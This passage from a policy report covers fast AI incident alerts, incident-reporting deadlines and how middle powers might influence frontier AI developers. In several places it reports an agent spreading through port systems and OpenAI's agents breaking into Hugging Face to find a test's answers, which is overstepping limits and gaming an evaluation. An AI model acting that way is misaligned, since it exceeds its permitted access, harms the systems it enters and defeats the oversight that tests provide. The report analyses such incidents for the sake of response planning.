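The speed is plausible, given that WannaCry spread around the world in a day and OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's systems in a weekend. Preparation helps most between hours 9 and 16, when one country understands the problem and others can still avoid it. It doesn't help in the first five hours, because nobody has noticed anything yet.

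The most valuable call is to the developer, which can block many copies of the agent at once if it can tell them apart from legitimate customers. A middle power with only a general enquiries address for an American company would lose much of this advantage. If the agent were using an open-weight model on hijacked computers, there would be no single place to block it, and the national cyber agencies would have to clean up each computer themselves.

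Officials can take some actions without a minister's approval. Port staff, for example, can cancel a password in minutes and restore it later if the alarm was false. Closing a port for a weekend is expensive and may delay food or medicine, so someone with political authority should make that decision. If governments rank possible actions beforehand by how disruptive they are, duty officers can start on the least disruptive ones while ministers consider the rest.

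The AI institutes would do most of their work after the first few hours. Britain's institute could run the agent on a simulated network to see what it does when it loses a password. Others could check the logs for signs that the agent behaves differently in their countries' systems. The results would help operators decide when it is safe to reconnect.

### Reporting deadlines are slower, and the reports stay at home

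AI laws already require developers to report some serious incidents. But these reports are mainly meant to inform regulators, and the deadlines are too long for an AI agent that spreads within hours.

| Rule | Deadline | Who gets the report | Must other countries hear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
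| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not outside the EU |
| EU cybersecurity rules (NIS2) | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller report | National response team or authority | Yes, other affected EU states |
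| International Health Regulations | 24 hours after a government's assessment | The WHO | The WHO can inform them |

In the imagined incident, the developer discovers the problem at hour 12 if nobody has called the developer before then. It would then have 72 hours to tell New York, according to The Paypers' news report *New York RAISE Act* (2026), which gives it until hour 84, early on Tuesday in London. The EU code gives a developer two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's normal deadline would expire more than two weeks after the cranes stopped.

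The developer might not have to report at all. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four categories require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Mission Local reported that a California official told a hearing in August the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI has since asked the state to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

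Even a report filed on time may never reach a foreign government. Californian officials may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first consider risks to trade secrets and national security, according to the text of the law on the legal database Counsel Stack. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The federal government could tell its allies what it learns, but California's reporting law does not require it to.

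The EU's AI Act offers a slightly better route. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and EU countries share confidential information with authorities elsewhere, once they have agreed on how to protect it. Canada, Japan or Kenya could negotiate such an arrangement now. It would allow the EU to share information with them but not oblige it to. To be useful in a crisis, the information would also have to reach them faster than the EU's own reporting deadlines require.

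A separate emergency notice would be better than requiring full reports within a few hours. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) recommends that AI companies notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate containment. The agency would then investigate and could order companies to improve their security. Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest sending a brief notice first and the details later when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. If the law allowed it, an agency could forward such a notice abroad in minutes.

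### False alarms, leaks and duplication

A network that sends fast warnings will sometimes be wrong. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed incidents let harm build up unnoticed. If Singapore woke nine duty officers every weekend for an ordinary software fault, they would soon stop answering. The best protection is to distinguish an alert from a full escalation, as Gomez and colleagues do. Members would respond to an alert only with simple precautions, such as checking logs for a particular account, so a mistake would waste an hour's work.

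Companies may also hesitate to raise an alarm that could later be used against them in court. The EU code of practice addresses this by not treating a report of a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Middle powers could apply the same principle to emergency notices.

Leaks are a more serious objection, because ten governments have more people and computers to compromise than two. If a warning describes a flaw that nobody has repaired, a leak could lead to a second attack. But the first message rarely needs to explain the method. In the imagined incident, ports needed to know only which password to cancel. A network could send a brief warning to every member and the full evidence only to those with the skills to use it and the security to protect it.

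This has the same drawback as IAPS's tiers of membership. Kenya might get an instruction without the evidence behind it, and would have to trust whoever sent it. That is probably acceptable in the first hours of an emergency, when a timely instruction is more useful than evidence that arrives too late. There is less reason to withhold the evidence once operators have repaired the flaw.

The strongest objection is that the network would duplicate existing arrangements. Cyber agencies already have duty desks, secure channels and foreign partners, and an AI agent breaking into a port's systems is also a cyberattack. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) argued in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* that governments should first see whether they can adapt existing cybersecurity arrangements and build new ones only where those fall short. They expected AI to change the speed and number of attacks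 more than their basic nature, at least in the short term.

The Hugging Face incident differed from attacks by people who use AI because no person had ordered it. Police and intelligence agencies look for an attacker's identity and motive, which would not have explained why a model was breaking into a company to find the answers to a test. The AI institutes understand such behaviour better and may already know whom to call at the developer. They would also be useful in crises that don't involve a break-in, such as when a model helps many users with a biological weapon.

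The AI institutes could join the existing cyber system instead of building a separate one. The cyber agency would run the duty desk, send the alerts, and call the AI institute when the evidence pointed to an AI agent or model. This would also make the plan affordable for small countries. Kenya would need a few AI specialists on call in rotation, rather than a second office staffed overnight.

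## Can middle powers influence frontier AI without the United States and China?

Alerts and emergency plans help a country cope with AI models that already exist. Some governments and campaigners also want to influence how American and Chinese companies build future models. Sceptics think this is unrealistic. Others point to four sources of influence: chip supplies, markets, independent testing and neutral verification between the two superpowers. So far these have mostly helped middle powers get technology and have done less to change how companies develop it. An information network can strengthen independent testing a good deal, but the other three only a little.

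### The sceptical case

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* makes the fullest sceptical case. It addresses AI safety campaigners, who have tried to influence American developers by passing laws in Europe, lobbying allied governments and collecting signatures for a treaty. Leicht argues that these efforts fail and do harm.

The EU's AI Act is the main test of Leicht's argument. Its influence abroad depends on the "Brussels effect", in which a company selling in Europe may find it cheaper to build one product that follows European rules than to make a separate version for Europe. Leicht thinks the code of practice for the most capable models is well designed, but he doubts that the EU would enforce it once it seriously bothered an American developer, which could ask the US government for help. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so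 it is too early to know whether he is right.

He also thinks the best moment for such rules has passed. Laws like the EU's data-protection regulation spread abroad while few politicians were paying attention, and companies had adapted before any serious opposition formed. AI is now far too prominent for that to happen again. He considers a treaty even less likely, because the United Nations has no real power over a subject when a major power objects.

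The harm comes from the reaction in the United States, where opponents can dismiss safety rules as "European-style". Campaigners also lose credibility at home if they ask a country to use its limited bargaining power for the whole world's benefit. Leicht credits the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI with being honest, in one proposal, about what real influence would take. The proposal involves middle powers threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure, and he considers it politically impossible.

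He would rather see safety specialists work on the effects of AI in their own countries. They could help governments defend against criminals and terrorists who use AI, protect workers and tax revenue, and plan for rapid change. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes a related case that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies.

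Other sceptics doubt that middle powers have much influence. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the Straits Times columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Tewari (2026) argues in *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era* that the old liberal order gave middle powers some part in setting norms in exchange for military and diplomatic support, but that they could not shape the order itself.

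Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, thinks the whole debate is misdirected because private companies now hold much of the power that middle powers seek. Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, has a market value between the annual economic output of Japan and that of Germany. This comparison exaggerates Nvidia's size, since market value reflects many years of expected profits and economic output covers only one year. There is also a strong counterexample from June, when Anthropic shut off its best models for everyone within hours of an American government order against foreign users. But Newman is right that a middle power often has to deal with both a foreign company and that company's government.

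The sceptics are most convincing about coercion and treaties. Their arguments barely apply to voluntary cooperation by developers, such as testing, and don't apply to exchanging information. A country that follows Leicht's advice and concentrates on its own defences still needs to know what new models can do.

### Chip supplies

Training frontier models requires advanced chips, which companies cannot make without European and Asian suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the circuits. South Korea makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Japan and several European countries supply materials, optics and measuring equipment. In principle, these countries could hold back supplies until American companies accepted certain safety rules.

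Middle powers that withheld chip-making supplies would be taking a huge risk. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, describes export controls on ASML's machines as a "desperation move" that might damage the Netherlands and the EU. American export rules already cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology, so Washington also has partial control over these exports. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises against using such supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. It recommends treating mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides.

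South Korea's strong position in the supply chain gained it time and an exemption from American export controls, but no influence over how American companies develop models. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Samsung and SK Hynix risked losing the American equipment that their Chinese factories needed. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) reports that Seoul obtained waivers, which kept the factories supplied. By mid-2025, American officials were signalling that they might revoke the waivers.

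The United Arab Emirates did better by offering money and energy. Leicht credits it with negotiating a change in American chip-export rules so it could buy the chips it wanted. He had seen no other middle power bargain so seriously over AI. This deal was also about access, and nothing in his account suggests that the Emirates asked for safer models in return. A country that badly needs chips has an obvious reason not to make that demand.

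### Markets and public purchasing

Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes middle powers and emerging economies as increasingly important partners, buyers and suppliers for the global AI industry. A government can use this position by setting rules for everyone who sells in its market, as the EU does, or by setting conditions on its own purchases.

Brookings recommends pooling public purchases. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work, 200 times the €10 billion of public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres). If European, Japanese and South Korean governments committed a fixed share of their purchases for several years, and opened their tenders to one another's companies, suppliers could borrow against those contracts and grow. Airbus started in a similar way, with binding orders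 from its first customers. Gaia-X, a European project for shared cloud computing, had little money and no product that anyone was responsible for delivering, and it never produced a serious competitor to American cloud companies.

The plan mostly concerns robots, factories and critical infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant than in general-purpose models. A hospital system bought this way might still run on an American or Chinese model. But if the hospital could switch models without rebuilding the whole system, the developer would have more reason to listen to the hospital.

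Governments could also make safety measures, such as an independent test of the model, a condition of these contracts, though Brookings does not propose this. World trade rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, so the conditions would have to apply to all suppliers or fall under a security exception.

### Independent testing

Funders have begun to pay for work on middle-power influence. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million for such projects, and names independent evaluation as one of the roles that middle powers can play. Britain started the first AI safety institute, and other countries copied it. (Leicht is one of the fund's advisers, so the two sides of this debate are closer than their arguments suggest.)

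A foreign institute that tests a model before release, as Britain's did with Fable 5, can influence the model without any power over its developer. If the developer fixes a weakness the testers found, users everywhere benefit. After release, published results can also persuade a bank or ministry to delay adopting a model.

This kind of influence avoids most of Leicht's objections because the developer has agreed to it. That reliance on agreement also limits it narrowly, since the company still decides whether to delay the launch. At present, Britain has most of this influence.

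### Neutral verification

Tran proposes that middle powers check claims about AI, a role that relies less on economic strength. Even the people who build modern AI models don't fully understand them, and companies and governments keep many details secret. Outsiders therefore judge a model by procedures such as audits, certificates and test records, much as drug regulators approve some medicines without fully understanding how they work. The United States and China cannot easily check each other's claims, so a country with technical skill and good relations with both could do the checking and gain some say in what counts as proof of safety.

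Tran calls such countries "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea delays firm commitments so that neither power can take it for granted. Singapore works with different partners on different subjects, and industry groups have adopted its AI governance framework as a template. India used its G20 presidency in 2023 to shift discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

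These cases show that middle powers can keep their options open and shape the wording of international texts, but none shows a middle power verifying a frontier model for a superpower. Tran presents the study as an initial exploration, not a full causal theory.

Suppose that the United States and China each promised to test whether new models could help someone make biological weapons. Singaporean inspectors might run the same secret questions on both countries' models and report only whether each had passed. Both governments would have to let the inspectors in, trust them with the questions and accept the result. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains that a government that sees advanced AI as a military resource will want to limit what third parties know about it, so either might refuse. Middle powers can therefore use neutral verification to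 influence frontier AI only if both superpowers consent.

### What an information network could strengthen

The four kinds of influence belong to different parts of government, and only testing is mainly the work of the AI safety institutes.

| Source of influence | Who controls it | What the Network could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplies | Trade ministries and a few companies | Evidence of how far the best models are ahead of those anyone can download |
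| Market rules and purchasing | Legislators, regulators and public buyers | Test methods that a law or contract can cite |
| Independent testing | Institutes, with the developer's consent | Comparable results, more languages, and staff who can check one another's work |
| Neutral verification | Governments that both superpowers trust | Common tests and trained inspectors, but not neutrality, since it has an American member and no Chinese one |

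Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap or open alternatives. They combine these factors into four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States would then have a reason and the means to restrict its best models, as it did briefly in June 2026. A country that made something the Americans needed would be in a much stronger position than one that had only a good relationship with them. The Carnegie paper concludes that holding a chokepoint in the supply chain helps in almost every future, and most when the risks to middle powers are greatest.

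If the gap between open models and the frontier is small, a government can use a capable open model that nobody can switch off, and its own AI institute can study it without asking permission. But criminals can download the model too, so the government needs good defences sooner.

Leicht put the gap at roughly four months in June and expected it to grow. The Network's members could track it by running the same tests on closed and open models every few months, using the July 2026 guidance to keep the results comparable. A finance minister could use that figure when deciding between a costly national model and a cheap open one. However, members could only test models they can access, so the real gap may be wider if companies withhold their best models.

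### Joining an American coalition

The American offer to middle powers is not yet settled. On 17 June, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to two people who spoke anonymously to CNBC. *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026) also lists OpenAI as a supporter, but Constantin reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international testing forum instead. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

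Such a coalition is attractive because it would include the government with the most power over leading developers, so its rules might apply to Anthropic and Google. The reports do not specify who could join, how members would vote or whether they would have a right to use American models. The timing was also awkward, because the proposal came so soon after the order against foreign users. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, warned in September that governments should take Anthropic's concerns about AI seriously, but not let them become a pretext for entrenching American companies or escalating the rivalry with China. Those companies proposed the coalition, so the same caution applies to it.

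The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group that works to secure supplies of minerals, chips and computing power. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August, Reuters reported a draft letter from the State Department saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it. The apparent target was a Chinese organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to also cover a group of middle powers.

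A country that aligns itself with the United States also needs a way to make it keep its side of the deal. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that allies help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI. It concedes that securing this access is the hard part, since Britain could do little if the Americans changed their minds.

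In the podcast interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), Leicht suggests that middle powers bargain with companies by building data centres quickly and renting them to American developers. In exchange, any model on sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. If the US government later tried to cut that country off, companies with billions invested there would lobby against it. Their lobbying might shorten a ban but would probably not prevent one. In June, Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep its foreign customers, but it still had to comply before arguing its case.

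### Coordinating with other middle powers

The alternative is for middle powers to rely more on one another. The most ambitious way to do this is to build their own frontier model. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. It would also need around three million advanced Nvidia chips. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start for a coalition, plans to use about 27,500 chips of a newer type.

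Such a coalition could afford the project. Leicht still thinks it probably won't happen, because treasuries would see no clear return and the United States could respond with tariffs, limits on chip exports or less intelligence sharing. Britain, Japan and South Korea might also prefer their own deals with Washington. The project also has a safety drawback, because it would add another competitor to a race that many of its likely members want to slow down.

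| | Alignment with the United States | Coordination among middle powers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the best models | Probably earlier, but Washington can withdraw it | None, unless the group builds its own or bargains for it |
| Price | Data centres, supplies and support for American policy on China | From staff time for joint tests to $500 billion for a frontier model |
| Say over the rules | A voice in a group led by the United States | An equal voice, but over models that others build |
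| Main danger | Dependence on one government's decisions | American retaliation, and members leaving for separate deals |

Few governments are choosing only one approach. In June, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies. Within weeks, Carney had reportedly accepted the idea of an American-led coalition. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that Carney also told an audience in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Brookings likewise recommends that middle powers work inside Pax Silica where interests align and alongside it where they need something of their own.

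This mixture is sensible for information, because a country loses nothing by having two sources of warnings, whereas depending on one supplier of chips is a serious weakness. If the United States ever enforced a rule against "duplicative" groups, joint testing would be one of the easiest activities to defend, because an American institute takes part.

### Should the United States stay in the Network?

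The other nine members would struggle to replace the American institute's expertise and its links with developers. Without the United States, the Network would probably keep its methods but improve them more slowly. Judging by the encryption case, its early warnings would suffer less.

American membership also makes it harder for the other members to plan together for the next American restriction, and may make them hesitate to publish unfavorable results about American models. Excluding the United States would solve these problems but do more harm than good, because it would confirm the suspicion that the Network exists to constrain American companies.

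Smaller groups would work better. Some members have already run tests without the United States, and those who want to compare their dependence on American models could also meet without it.

### Should China join?

Governments have argued over Chinese participation since the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Britain invited China to Bletchley Park despite reported resistance from other countries and unease in its own parliament, according to the British Foreign Policy Group's commentary *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Both China and the United States signed the summit's declaration, but China has never joined the Network. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, urged Britain's foreign secretary to raise AI during a visit to Beijing.

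Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, argues that the two superpowers can cooperate without trust or consensus, because a model that helps terrorists is dangerous wherever it was built. The two countries also seem to share some worries. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds a shared instinct that someone should test models for four specific dangers before release. Some of those tests will be secret, but scientists could standardise others for anyone to use.

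The institutes can already test Chinese models that anyone can download, so Chinese membership would do little to help them study those. It would matter for models that Chinese companies have not released and for accidents inside those companies. A regular meeting could also give officials a number to call in an emergency.

Members would be reluctant to share ways of bringing out a model's hacking abilities if a Chinese institute also received them, and the United States might leave the network. The most useful material would then move into private meetings, and the ten members could share less than before.

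China has its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July 2026 with 29 founding members, nearly three times as many as the Network has. Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics, warn that competing G7-led and Chinese-led systems could split technical standards. A company might then have to test the same model twice, and governments would find it harder to compare the results.

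Joint work on harmless tests would be a good start. For example, a Chinese institute and Singapore could repeat the Network's pilot exercise together. Each would learn how carefully the other works without revealing anything dangerous.

### More members from Africa, Asia and Latin America

The case for wider membership is partly technical. The Network tested models in Telugu and Hindi although India was not a member, and Kenya is its only African member. Local institutes would notice mistakes that outsiders miss and would know which kinds of fraud or political violence to test for.

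Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes Brazil, India, Mexico and South Africa as experimenting with their own AI strategies that focus on more than the contest between the United States and China. Brazil is writing laws on AI and has a large market. India has close ties with Washington and with many poorer countries, so a test method that India adopted could spread to more countries than one from London. Keeping the Network closed could also have political consequences, because it would give these countries more reason to look to the Chinese organisation for standards.

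Adding members would slow agreement and make secrets harder to keep. Some new institutes would have only a few staff, who might spend much of their time travelling to meetings. New members might also have as small a role in the joint tests as Kenya has had. Admitting five more countries on those terms would make the membership list look better but give those countries little capability.

Giving new members substantial work from the start would be more useful. The Network could invite Brazil, India or Nigeria to lead a test in its own languages, with access to the models and help from an experienced institute, and offer full membership afterwards. This would let the founders see how the newcomer works and help the newcomer judge whether membership is worth the effort.

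### Do global limits need both superpowers?

In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argued for including both superpowers in a wider agreement. Britain can use its G20 presidency in 2027 to lead work on guardrails against losing control of increasingly powerful AI, but it needs the United States and China to take part. The need for both is hard to dispute for any limit on how companies train models, because if only one superpower accepted the limit, the other could continue, and the first would have a strong reason to drop out.

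Getting both the United States and China to accept it will be difficult. Leicht argues that even an equal slowdown would have unequal effects, because the United States has staked more on reaching very advanced AI soon, while China would gain time to catch up in chip-making. In September, all G20 members, including both superpowers, backed principles that favour existing regulators and rules aimed at demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. This shows that the superpowers can agree on a text about AI, but a government could cite that text against limits meant to prevent loss of control of future models, since much of that harm has not happened yet.

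Even without the United States and China, middle powers can test released models, share warnings, set conditions on what they buy and require companies in their markets to report incidents. These measures would not stop a dangerous training run in California or Hangzhou, but they could reduce the damage afterwards. The tests and reports would also give negotiators better evidence.

The British government plans to seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from members of parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This may be the wrong order, because if the G20 talks stall, the United States and China will in effect have delayed a British law as well as a global one. Britain could pass a short law on incident reporting in the meantime, which would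 still be useful if the talks succeeded.
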